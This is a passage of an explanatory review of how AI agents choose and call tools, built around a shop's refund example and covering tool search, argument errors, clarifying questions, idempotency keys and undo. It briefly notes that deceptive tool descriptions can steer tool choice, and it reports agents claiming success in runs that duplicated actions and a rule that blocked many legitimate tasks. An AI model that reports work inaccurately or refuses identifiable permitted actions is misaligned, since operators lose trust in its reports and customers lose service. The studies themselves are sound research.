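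However, when the capable tool also used the name "recipient_id", GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials. In the rest, the awkward field name led them to pick the wrong tool, which had no way to copy anyone in. The models ran with their reasoning switched off or set to the minimum, so they might do better with more reasoning.

#### Favourite providers

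Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, studied the same kind of choice with real web services. They formed ten groups of five interchangeable services, for example five weather forecasts, and wrote 100 requests for each group. Every request ran five times, with each service at the top of the list once. If a model had no preference, each service would get 20% of the calls. The researchers measured the distance from this even split:

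```
δ = ½ Σ_i |P_i − 1/K|
```

P_i is the share of calls that service i receives, and K is the number of services. δ is the share of calls that would have to move to make the split even. If one service gets 60% of the calls and the other four get 10% each, δ is 0.4.

Averaged over the groups, δ for preference among services was between 0.25 and 0.37 for the seven models tested. The same measure for position on the list ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. Models relied more on position when no service stood out. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had the weakest preference among services and the strongest for position. Most of the newer models favoured the same services, so a provider they pass over could lose business from many agents at once.

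The best predictor of a service's share was how closely its description matched the request. But the seven features the researchers measured, including length and promotional wording, together explained less than 40% of the variation. Training explains some of the rest. When the researchers further trained the small model Qwen3-8B on text full of references to one service, that service's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%.

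In *BiasBusters*, scrambling the parameters had the least effect. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, but Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled only each parameter's description and kept its name, while Li and colleagues changed the names and grouping. Both studies found that a tool's description matters. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Faghih and colleagues in which edited descriptions increased a tool's use more than tenfold. Providers can also exploit this effect with deceptive text.

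To remove the bias, Blankenstein and colleagues had a small model list all the services that could handle a request, and software then picked one at random. Of the services the model listed, 99.6% were suitable, but it missed 11.4% of all the suitable ones. Picking at random is fair to competing providers of, for example, weather forecasts, but a shop with two refund tools would do better to remove one, especially if only one of them also closes the order.

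### Why large catalogues cause trouble

The more tools a model has, the more chances it has to confuse two of them. *HumanMCP* (Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models from 2024 and early 2025 on lists containing one correct tool and a growing number of others. The models chose correctly about 98% of the time with 10 tools and about 88% with 100. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only one tested on longer lists, fell to 87.4% with 500 tools and 65% with 2,000. Current models are much stronger, so the exact figures are out of date. Some of the errors may also have been harmless, because a list of 2,000 real tools probably contains several that do the same job, and the test accepted only one.

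Tool definitions also take up space in the context window. In an example from Anthropic, five servers, including GitHub and Slack, have 58 tools whose definitions use about 55,000 tokens before the user has written anything. One of Anthropic's own set-ups had reached 134,000 tokens. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent in which the definitions of MCP tools took up 40% of the available context at startup. Loading a short summary of each server, and the full definitions only when the agent needed them, reduced this to under 5%.

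Tool search applies the same idea to individual tools. If the shop's agent had 300 tools for orders, stock, accounting and marketing, a refund could run like this:

1. The harness gives the model the definitions of a search tool and a few tools that it uses all the time. It holds back the rest.
2. The model calls the search tool with a query such as "refund order".
3. The search compares the query with the names and descriptions of all 300 tools and returns the best few matches.
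4. The full definitions of those tools enter the model's context.
5. The model picks one and writes an ordinary tool call.

The search can look for a pattern of letters, or rank tools by the words they share with the query. BM25, a common formula for this ranking, gives rare words more weight. A third option is to compare vectors that represent meaning, which can match "money back" with "refund". In Anthropic's example, about 77,000 tokens of context were in use before any work began, and tool search reduced this to 8,700.

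*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that several now work this way. Anthropic's Claude Code initially loads only a core subset of its 43 tools. By default, OpenAI's Codex leaves tools from MCP servers out of the initial context and finds them with BM25 search. Hermes uses search only when the tool definitions would fill more than 10% of the context.

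Search can also improve accuracy. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, it raised the score of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74% and that of Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. The company published neither the tasks nor the number of tools, so it is hard to tell how much another system would gain. The smaller gain for the newer model could mean that it handles long lists better, though it also had less room to improve. Anthropic considers search less useful for fewer than ten tools because it adds a step, so the shop's original four tools don't need it.

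### A test with up to 2,000 tools

*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) compares ways of offering tools to an agent. In plain MCP, the model gets every tool definition and every result. In code mode, it searches for tools and calls them from a short program, as in the earlier travel expenses example. A third version adds a router, a small model that picks the tools before the agent starts. The agent in the table is Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. Each cell gives the share of tasks it completed and the average number of tokens per task.

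| Tools | Plain MCP | Code mode | Router with code mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 90%, 16,076 tokens | 100%, 4,112 tokens | 100%, 5,045 tokens |
| 200 | 80%, 148,047 tokens | 100%, 7,766 tokens | 100%, 15,176 tokens |
| 2,000 | 0%, definitions exceed the context | 90%, 11,942 tokens | 90%, 31,016 tokens |

With only ten tasks, a difference of ten percentage points is a single task. The growth in token use is clearer, as is the complete failure of plain MCP with 2,000 tools, whose definitions don't fit in the context window.

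Rai's main experiment used 119 tasks, all with 42 tools. Code mode raised the success rate from 85.7% to 99.2% for Qwen and from 36.1% to 55.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano. The increase for Google's Gemma-4-26B, from 86.6% to 89.1%, was within the margin of error. All three models used 70% to 90% fewer tokens in code mode.

A shorter list of tools can't explain all of this. When the router picked a few tools and the agent called them in the ordinary way, Qwen completed slightly fewer tasks than with plain MCP, and Gemma completed the same number. Only Nemotron, the weakest of the three models, completed more. Putting the router in front of code mode brought no statistically clear improvement.

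The information in the definitions made a larger difference. For code mode, Rai wrote notes describing what each tool returns, such as a list or a record with certain fields. The notes help because the model has to write code that handles a result before the tool returns it. Without them, Gemma's success rate in code mode fell by 22.7 points and Nemotron's by 39.5, which left both well below their results with plain MCP, while Qwen's fell by only 1.7 points.

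### When the search misses the tool

A search may leave out the right tool's definition, which a full list would at least include. Suppose the payment company has named its refund tool reverse_payment and described it as "Reverse a captured payment." A keyword search for "refund order" will miss it but find cancel_order. The model then has one plausible tool and no sign that a better one exists.

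Laddha and colleagues measured how often this happens when software searches 2,000 tools once, using the user's own words, and passes the ten best matches to Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Search method | Right tool among the ten | Right tool chosen |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 61.1% | 59% |
| TF-IDF, another method based on shared words | 75.2% | 68% |
| Sentence encoder | 87.6% | 76% |
| No search, all 2,000 tools in context | always present | 65% |

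The third column cannot exceed the second, because the model can choose only from the tools the search returns. BM25 missed the right tool so often that the model did better with no search at all. With the sentence encoder, the search missed the right tool in 12.4% of cases, and the model chose wrongly among the ten tools returned in another 11.6%.

A longer shortlist is more likely to include the right tool, but it also makes the model more likely to pick a wrong one. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on shortlists drawn from 370 functions. When the right tool was on the list, the model picked it 93.1% of the time from an adaptive list of about two tools and 87.1% of the time from a list of five. But the adaptive list included the right tool less often, so overall the model chose correctly 71.7% of the time with the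 adaptive list and 73.3% with the list of five.

Comparing 93.1% with 87.1% also makes the short list look better than it is, because the short list leaves out many of the hard cases. When the search had ranked the right tool second to fifth, the model chose the right tool from the five-tool list 60.9% of the time. Multiplying the published rates for the short list gives about 48%. For a refund, it seems safer to show the model a few too many tools.

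An agent that writes its own queries can try again, but it has to realise what it is missing. *SING* (2026) gives an example from MCP-Atlas. The user asked for the moon phase on the month and day that the author of *The Haunting of Hill House* died, but in the year the book was published. The agent needed to find out when the author, Shirley Jackson, died. It searched only for variants of "moon phase historical date" and for a general Wikipedia tool. It never searched for a tool that looks up biographies, so even a perfect search engine could not have found it one.

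Similar queries often return the same tools. The system in *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) therefore excludes the tools an agent already has and returns the best ones the agent hasn't seen. If a call fails because an input is missing, the agent can also search for a tool that supplies it.

An agent needs a fallback when a router misses tools, but that fallback needs a limit. Rai's router found only 65% of the needed tools in its first round of search in the catalogue of 200 tools, and 44% in the catalogue of 2,000. The agent still completed nine of ten tasks with 2,000 tools because it could search the whole catalogue itself when the router's selection fell short. In an earlier version, the agent could instead keep requesting more tools without limit. Each request added more long tool definitions, some tasks used up to 900,000 tokens, and the agent completed only four of ten.

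If no search turns up the right tool, the agent should say so. Some of MetaTool's questions test this by offering no suitable tool. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 84.3% of these questions correctly, GPT-4.1 mini 76.3% and the small Llama-3.2-3B 43.6%. An agent that makes this mistake in the shop might cancel the order because cancel_order was the closest match it found. Anthropic advises developers to keep the three to five most-used tools loaded at all times and to use the system prompt to list the other kinds of tools available. The shop would then keep refund_order loaded so that the agent never has to search for it.

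## The right tool with the wrong arguments

An agent that correctly chooses refund_order still has to fill in an order number, an amount and a reason. Malformed parameters were the main cause of only 6.9% of the failures in MCP-Atlas, but an argument can also be well formed and wrong, which is much harder to catch.

### What software can check

Whether software notices a wrong argument depends on what it can compare the argument with.

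| Argument | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed | The amount is "thirty-eight euros", or the order number is missing | Checking the call against the schema |
| Well formed but false | Order A-1402, which doesn't exist | Looking it up in the order database |
| Real but unintended | Order A-1024, which another customer placed | Comparing it with who is asking and what they want |

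Software can catch some unintended values if it has a second source of information to check them against. The shop's system can compare the owner of order A-1024 with the customer who is logged in. If refund_order expects euros and the model writes 3800, the amount in cents, the system can catch the mistake because the refund would exceed the order total of €83. But if the tool expects cents and the model writes 38, the customer gets 38 cents, which no upper limit on refunds can prevent. The €83 refund for one broken lamp also passes, because it equals the order total. If a coding agent names the production database instead of the test copy, the call is still valid if the agent can reach both, because both databases exist.

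In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) counted wrong targets separately from wrong tools. They gave five models 60 office tasks, such as moving a meeting or emailing one of several people called Alex. When the models had to act, they never chose the wrong tool, but they acted on the wrong person, event or document in 24% to 26% of runs. That rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Models that called tools directly always failed when the right calendar event depended on its date, but never failed when they had to choose between versions of a document. Five of the 60 tasks had no single right answer, so any action on them counted as wrong.

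### Schema-enforced generation

Developers can rule out most malformed arguments with schema-enforced generation, or constrained decoding, which works for arguments much as it does for tool names. *ExtractBench* (2026) describes the version that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer for structured output. The provider compiles the schema into a grammar, which determines what may come next at each point in the text. At each step, the software excludes every token that would break the schema, and the model picks from the rest:

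```
p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(s) over all allowed tokens s,   if t is allowed
p′(t) = 0,                                         if t is not allowed
```

Here p(t) is the probability that the model originally gave to token t, and p′(t) is its probability after the exclusion.

Suppose the model is filling in the reason field of the refund call, and treat each possible reason as one token. The model gives 70% to "broken", which is the customer's word, 25% to "damaged" and 5% to "other". The schema doesn't allow "broken", so the software removes it. "Damaged" then rises to 25/30, or about 83%, so the constraint has probably repaired the call. At the amount field, the model might give 90% to 38 and 10% to 83. Both are numbers, so the schema allows both and their probabilities stay the same. The schema would also allow an amount of 3800, or the number of somebody else's order.

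As with tool names, the constraint can hide a mistake. If the customer gave no order number and the model starts a refund call anyway, without the constraint it might leave the field out, and the harness would reject the call. With the constraint, the model has to write some string, which could be a real order number. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that constraints on small models sometimes turned visible format failures into "valid wrong decisions".

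Other tests also found that valid calls are often wrong. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested four model families on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. Enforcing the schema made more of the output valid, but for the Llama and Mistral models, whose output was already valid, it did not make the output more correct. In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026), the constraint corrected a model that had written PerPage for a field named perPage. Other calls satisfied the schema, but the scorer rejected them because their values were wrong.

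Some tests would miss such errors. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) scores the content of a function call separately from its structure. Half the marks for content are for choosing the right function and half are for including the required parameters, so the €83 refund would get full marks for content.

Providers also enforce only part of the JSON Schema standard, according to *ExtractBench*. A developer who writes a maximum amount into the schema therefore has to check that the provider enforces it.

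### Counting argument errors

*ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 models on 150 requests and counted how often they made the seven types of error listed earlier. The table shows how many of the calls by GPT-4, the best model, were free of each error. The examples come from various models or from the shop.

| Error | Example | GPT-4 calls without it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few calls | Asked about a film and where to stream it, the model looks up only the film | 84% |
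| Repeated calls | It looks up order A-1042 over and over | 100% |
| Wrong argument value | Asked for jokes about food, it requests jokes about the workplace | 94% |
| Wrong argument name | It writes "releasestart" for a field named "startyear" | 94% |
| Wrong argument type | It writes the text "True" where the tool needs a true-or-false value | 93% |
| Invented function name | It calls process_refund | 94% |
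| Invalid format | It describes the refund in prose | 100% |

ToolScan counts a missing required argument as a wrong value, although a schema check easily catches missing arguments and often can't catch wrong values. Kokane and colleagues also found that several models ignored optional arguments, so the tool used its defaults, as in the €83 refund.

Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, count incorrect, missing and extra parameters separately. They tested 24 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, on 1,750 tasks for real web services in many languages. Of GPT-4o's parameter errors, 53.7% were incorrect parameters, 21.2% were missing ones and 25.1% were extra ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly the same split. For Hammer2.1-7B, a small model built for tool calling, 64.3% of parameter errors were missing parameters. A schema check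 would find many of the missing and extra parameters, but it would find the incorrect ones only if they broke a rule about type or format.

Newer models seldom leave out required arguments, but they still often supply the wrong ones. *AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in puzzle rooms where they have to run unfamiliar tools and feed the results into other tools. On puzzles with 20 connected tools and items, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted a required argument an average of 0.3 times per puzzle, over about 101 calls. GPT-5.4 did so 1.1 times, and two weaker models, GPT-5 and MiniMax-M2, did so 10.9 and 13.4 times. Of the eleven models analyzed, only GPT-5 used the wrong call format at a measurable rate.

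Guo and colleagues also traced where models got the arguments that depended on earlier steps. On the smallest puzzles, most models took 77% to 90% of these arguments from the correct results. On the 20-part puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 52.6% and Opus 4.6 for 48.0%, while weaker models fell below 20%. The other arguments were guesses or results from the wrong tool. The puzzles make guessing attractive because after a failed call the environment reports which parameters were wrong and the agent can try again, whereas a refund tool may pay out on the first wrong guess.

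### Why models guess

*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a user who wants to add a company's stock to a watchlist but doesn't name the company. The model picks Apple and adds it. When the user then specifies Zeta Corp, the model adds that too but leaves Apple on the list. A model the researchers trained to deal with uncertainty asks for the company's name before adding anything.

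Missing details are a common problem in requests. For NoisyToolBench, *Learning to Ask* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,000 requests for 100 web services from ten volunteers and sorted the faulty ones. Of these, 56.0% lacked essential information, such as the time for an alarm. Another 17.3% contained errors, 15.3% asked for something the tools couldn't do, and 11.3% could refer to several things.

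The guessing may have another cause besides next-token prediction. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out that developers mainly train models to answer questions, and much less to judge when to ask one.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models often recognise an ambiguous question and answer it anyway. The study tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on general-knowledge questions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, though these rates somewhat overstate their ability because many also called clear questions ambiguous. When the task was simply to answer, they nearly always did, and even the Claude models asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. The models asked even less often when given background documents.

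In the conversations studied in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), people also rarely asked about an ambiguous reference and usually acted on an assumption. Human text may therefore contain few examples of the clarifying questions that a refund agent needs to ask.

### When agents ask

Telling a model to check for missing or incorrect details before each call helps a lot. With ordinary prompting, GPT-4o asked the right question for 52% of the NoisyToolBench requests that lacked information, and o3-mini did so for none. When Wang and colleagues added this instruction, the rates rose to 90% and 78%. The share of requests that led to correct calls rose from 48% to 58% for GPT-4o and from 16% to 54% for o3-mini.

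An agent can also ask a question through a tool call. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gives agents a tool named ask_user, whose only required input is the question. The harness can then record each question and pass it to the customer.

Newer models still struggle to tell when they should ask. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. In one version the agent should act, and in the other it should ask or refuse. A model gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so a model that always asks scores zero. The best score was 69.4% of pairs when the detail was a missing parameter (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 53.3% when it was an ambiguous request (GLM-5). When models should have asked or refused, they did so about as often on tasks that would change something (63.0% of responses) as on tasks that only asked for information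 (62.0%).

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that whether an agent asks the user also depends on what a lookup returns. In one of their 16 tasks, a user wants to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", but two reservations match. The table shows how often agents acted without asking, averaged over the tasks. The newest models are Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6.

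| What the search returns | Earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two matches, without any hint of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| One of two, with a count of both | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

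Whenever the search results included a count showing a second reservation, the newest models opened that reservation and then cancelled neither. Without a hint, they cancelled the one they could see. Better models alone can't fix this mistake. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every permitted lookup returns the same thing whether one record matches or two, an agent is equally likely to act before asking in both cases. It can protect customers with two reservations only by also questioning those with one. The note had this effect on the newest models, which rarely acted even when there was only one match. A count works better because the agent can act when there is one match and ask when there are two.

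A user's claim can make models more or less careful when a search contradicts it. Among earlier models that reliably acted when nothing was wrong, if the user said a folder or other record was empty but the search counted an item inside, the models acted in 28% of runs, compared with 67% when the user made no such claim. But when the user said there was only one reservation and the search counted two, they acted in 78% of runs, up from 65% without the claim.

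### The price of a question

Customers get annoyed if an agent keeps asking them things. Let p be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of asking. Asking pays when

```
p × L > c
```

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent has misread which items the customer wants refunded, and a wrong refund costs the shop €45. The expected loss is €2.25, so a question that costs €1 in delay and lost patience is worth asking. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is €0.45 and the agent should go ahead without asking. For a weather lookup, the loss from a mistake is close to zero. In practice, the chance of a mistake is hard to estimate, and an email to the wrong customer may do harm that has no clear price.

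Babu and Indukuri tested a rule that lets an agent act only if it is sure enough of the target. It gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the request, and then requires

```
s(best) > τ   and   s(best) − s(second best) > δ
```

The threshold τ excludes weak matches, and δ excludes near ties. The experiment used structured prompts in place of actual scores. The rule eliminated actions on the wrong target, but the share of completed tasks fell from 74.0% to 31.7%.

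Babu and Indukuri report no unnecessary questions, but they checked for them only in tasks without similar alternatives. In their figures, the rule stopped the agent in 68.3% of all runs, though only 8.3% of runs had no single right answer. So in 60% of runs, it stopped the agent even though the right target was identifiable. Agents that acted directly got at least 70% of those cases right. Using this rule for every refund would probably annoy many of a shop's customers.

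Stronger prompting has a similar drawback. After Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to check for gaps, it asked an average of 0.62 needless questions on requests with missing information. Gemini 1.5 averaged 5.34 in a set-up that let it explore several possible solutions.

An agent can often look up an answer instead of asking the user. The shop's agent can read the lamp's price from the order, but only the customer knows whether a replacement would be acceptable. Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent act on an assumption only if it has checked that the assumption is true, the user has settled the matter, or it tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

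### Tools that are harder to misuse

A better tool definition can prevent some mistakes and expose others. The shop could replace refund_order with this tool:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_item",
  "description": "Refund one item from a delivered order in full.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_item_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Item ID from get_order, e.g. A-1042-LAMP"
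      },
      "price_eur_cents": {
        "type": "integer",
        "description": "Price in euro cents, e.g. 3800 for €38. The call fails if this differs from the recorded price."
      },
      "reason": { "enum": ["damaged", "not_delivered", "other"] }
    },
    "required": ["order_item_id", "price_eur_cents", "reason"]
  }
}
```

The identifier now names the lamp. Anthropic recommends precise parameter names, such as user_id instead of user, and found that replacing long random identifiers with readable ones made Claude more accurate in retrieval tasks. Readable identifiers are easier to copy correctly, but they also have to be unique, since several people can share a name like "Sophia Silva". Even then, the model can pick A-1042-KETTLE instead of the lamp's identifier, because both are valid.

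The field name and description state the unit, and the tool compares the price with its own records. The comparison catches a price given in euros, or the kettle's price paired with the lamp's identifier. But if the model picks the kettle by mistake and also copies the kettle's price, the two match and the refund goes through.

The new tool has no optional fields, so the model can't accidentally refund the whole order by leaving out the amount. But the tool also can't give a customer €10 back for a scratched lamp. If a field is required and the model doesn't know the value, it may invent one. The harness can fill in an order number that the shop's software already has. It can also set the choice between test and production, though someone still has to configure that correctly.

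Developers can also include example calls in a definition. In Anthropic's illustration, the schema for a support-ticket tool requires the due date to be text but doesn't specify whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024", or when an urgent ticket needs contact details. Three sample tickets, one detailed, one shorter and one with only a title, make both conventions clear. In Anthropic's internal test, such examples raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%. The company didn't publish the tasks, and it expects less benefit for tools with a single obvious parameter. Examples also don't help when the model knows how to write an order number but not which order the customer means.

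Whether an agent changes the right account can depend on the lookup. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to the shop in τ-bench. When the lookup returned this customer first, earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. They then built a lookup that also asks for the street and returns an account only if the street matches. Agents using it completed nearly as many tasks as when only one customer had that name and postcode, provided the customer knew the street and told the truth. A customer who has moved and forgotten the old address may not get a refund, and someone who knows a neighbour's name and address can still pass the check.

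## Running the call: order, retries and undo

A correct call can still go wrong if it runs before a step it depends on, or if it runs twice because the network lost a reply.

### Calls that come too early

The refund_item tool needs the lamp's identifier and price, and the model can get both only from get_order. Qian, Su and colleagues (2025), in *CostBench*, tested ten models on this kind of dependency with 381 travel-planning requests. Let S be the set of data the agent has obtained so far, I(T) the data that tool T needs, and O(T) the data it returns:

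```
T can run only if   I(T) ⊆ S
after T has run     S becomes S ∪ O(T)
```

In one example, the model has searched for places and must filter the results by availability and then by location. It calls the location filter straight away, although the prompt gives the order.

Such calls made up 1,093 of the 1,142 failed calls in the main test. Three models (Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1) made 979 of them, while GPT-5 made one and Gemini 2.5 Pro none. All 19 of Qwen3-32B's failed calls instead had a wrong name or parameter. The problem may therefore be mostly solved for strong models on short tasks. When the tasks had eight steps instead of five, 1.8% of GPT-5's calls were invalid.

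The tools in CostBench reject calls that come too early, but many real tools don't. If the shop's agent calls send_email before refund_order has returned a confirmation, the email may promise a refund that never arrives. The harness can enforce the sequence itself, for example by refusing to refund an order until get_order has returned it in the same conversation.

### The lost reply

Suppose refund_order pays the €38, but the network loses the confirmation. The harness gets a timeout, as it would if the request had never arrived. If the agent tries again, the customer receives €76. Capping refunds at the order total wouldn't prevent this, because the order cost €83. But if the agent gives up and the request never arrived, the customer receives nothing.

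The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label by which the server recognises a repeat:

1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a key for this refund, such as "refund-A-1042-LAMP", and sends it with the call.
2. The server pays €38 and stores the key together with the result.
3. The reply gets lost, and the harness sends the same call again with the same key.
4. The server finds the key, pays nothing and returns the stored result.

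This makes the refund idempotent, meaning it has the same effect whether it runs once or several times. According to *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), the payment company Stripe also rejects a repeated key if the other arguments have changed. A second attempt for €83 under the first refund's key would therefore fail.

The key has to identify the intended refund, and not just the attempt. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute it from the call:

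```
k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)
```

The payload is the call's arguments, and the timestamp bucket is a period such as five minutes. If the customer reports a second broken €38 lamp from the same order within that period, refund_order gets the same arguments and the same key, so the server doesn't refund the second lamp. If the model repeats a lost call in the next period, the key changes and the server may issue the same refund twice. A key based on the item's identifier avoids both problems if each item can be refunded only once.

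The server also needs one shared record of the keys. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, any copy of a server can handle any request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If each copy kept its own record, a retry that reached a different copy would look like a new request.

### Why checking first is not enough

Without keys, an agent can check whether the refund exists before trying again. Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper that does this automatically and retries only if the intended effect is missing. The check has to cover the whole effect, because a refund record may exist with the status "failed", and a check that only looks for a record would report success.

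Li tested how well checking helps an agent avoid duplicate actions, using six simulated services for jobs such as billing customers and publishing posts. The experiment covered nine models and 25,930 runs, most with a deliberate fault. A ledger recorded everything the services actually did, including any duplicates. The table shows how often four of the models duplicated an action. In the original set-up, only two of the eleven kinds of action that need a key accepted one.

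| What happened | What the agent saw | Few tools accept keys | All such tools accept keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action ran, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 9% | 4% |
| The action ran, but the server reported an error | Error | 21% | 6% |
| The request was still on its way and ran later | Timeout | 61% | 9% |
| Half of a batch ran | Timeout | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% | 7% |

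Overall, keys cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. These figures apply only after a fault has occurred, so they don't show how often a real shop would pay customers twice.

Careful models handle the first row well. The six strongest models in the study duplicated an action in only 0.5% of these runs because they checked before retrying. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs because they checked, found nothing, and retried before that request took effect.

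Li proves that no agent can avoid this by checking alone. Li compares a request that never arrives with one that arrives after a delay δ. In the first case, an agent that always completes the job within time T must retry within that time. If δ > T + λ, where λ is the delay before a completed action shows up in a lookup, the agent sees the same things in both cases until it retries. It therefore retries in the second case too and duplicates the action.

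Waiting helps if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When every late request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking raised the share of runs with the right result and no duplicates to 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, assuming a maximum of one hour raised that share to only 84%, and runs took almost 50 minutes on average. With keys on all tools and a harness that attached them, the share was 94% and runs took 1.5 minutes.

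Agents attached a key in 98% of runs when every tool accepted one. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". A harness that creates the key and keeps it fixed would prevent both.

Other safeguards made things worse. Automatically retrying failed requests, as many standard libraries do, cut the share of fully correct runs from 72% to 50%. In another test, GPT-6 Sol was told that the harness would check before any retry. The model then asked the human operator for help less often, and its duplicate rate for late requests rose from 50% to 71%, because the harness couldn't detect those requests either.

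The shop may not learn about a duplicate from the agent. In the main test, the agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

### Calls that interfere with each other

Suppose a clerk refunds the lamp while the agent is still reading the order. Both saw that the lamp hadn't been refunded, so both issue a refund. A key that only the agent's harness uses doesn't prevent this. Programmers call this kind of error a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because the facts change between the check and the action.

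*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) uses 66 tasks to test for vulnerabilities that arise when data changes between an agent's check and the action that relies on it. Lilienthal and Hong rewrote prompts, monitored the data for changes, and combined the check and the action into one tool. Together, these measures reduced the rate of these vulnerabilities in the agents' runs only from 12% to 8%.

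A browser agent chooses a button and clicks a moment later. If the page changes in between, the click can do something the agent didn't intend, as *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes. A review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that researchers found this flaw in ten open-source browser agents.

The most reliable place to check for an earlier refund is inside the payment system, which can refuse to pay if a refund for the lamp already exists. It has to check and pay in one step, so that no other refund can go through in between.

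A model's own calls can also interfere with each other when it writes several in one response, since it writes them all before seeing any result. If refund_order and send_email run at the same time and the refund fails, the customer still gets the email. If two calls each read an order's notes, add a line and save the whole text, the second save can erase the first call's line.

### When the model writes a program

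In programmatic tool calling, as in the travel expenses program described earlier, the model writes a script that pauses at each call while the harness runs the tool, then continues with the result. In Anthropic's tests on complex research tasks, this reduced average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. It also saves time, because a script with 20 calls needs one response from the model instead of 20. Accuracy on an internal search test rose slightly, from 25.6% to 28.5%.

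The drawback is that the model doesn't inspect each result before the next call. Suppose a whole batch of lamps was faulty and the model writes this script:

```python
for order in await find_orders(product="lamp", complaint="broken"):
    await refund_order(order_id=order["id"], reason="damaged")
```

The script leaves out the amount, so every customer gets a refund for the whole order. If the model made the calls one at a time, it might stop after seeing €83 in the first confirmation, but the script continues through all 300 orders. If it crashes after 140 and the model restarts it from the top, the first 140 customers may get two refunds unless the calls include idempotency keys.

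Anthropic recommends the method for operations that are independent or safe to retry, and considers it less useful when the model should reason about all the intermediate results. Developers choose which tools a script may call. The shop could let scripts call get_order but not refund_order, so that a script collects the orders and the model then makes each refund separately.

### Making mistakes recoverable

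A shop can't prevent every wrong call, but it can make some of them easier to reverse.

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | The tool returns "would refund €83 for two items" and pays nothing | The model may misread the preview, or the order may change before the real call |
| Delayed deletion | A deleted customer record stays restorable for 30 days | Somebody has to notice the mistake in time |
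| Separate backup | The shop copies its order database every night to a place the agent can't reach | Restoring the copy erases orders placed since then |
| Compensating action | The shop asks the customer to return €45 | The customer may refuse |
| Transaction | Several database changes take effect together or not at all | It can't take back an email |

Several research systems combine these methods. *Cordon* (2026) makes an agent's local changes in a separate copy of the data and holds outward actions, such as emails, in an outbox. It checks the whole sequence before it applies the changes and releases the actions. For order A-1042, such a check could compare the refund with the email before either takes effect, but the comparison would not reveal an error if both contained the same wrong amount.

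Other systems act first and undo their actions if something goes wrong. *POLAR* (2026) describes two. SagaLLM plans a compensating action for each step in advance and, after a failure, runs these actions in reverse order. STRATUS uses a separate undo agent that keeps a stack of the actions taken and reverses them if they have made the situation worse.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back.

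### What undo leaves behind

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools from 20 MCP servers into five classes.

| Class | Share of tools | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 62.1% | Looking up an order |
| Restorable | 5.8% | Editing a private note after saving the old text |
| Compensable at a known cost | 3.4% | Cancelling an order that the shop can re-enter for a fixed fee |
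| Hard to recover | 7.3% | Changing who has access to customer accounts |
| Irreversible | 21.5% | Emailing a customer |

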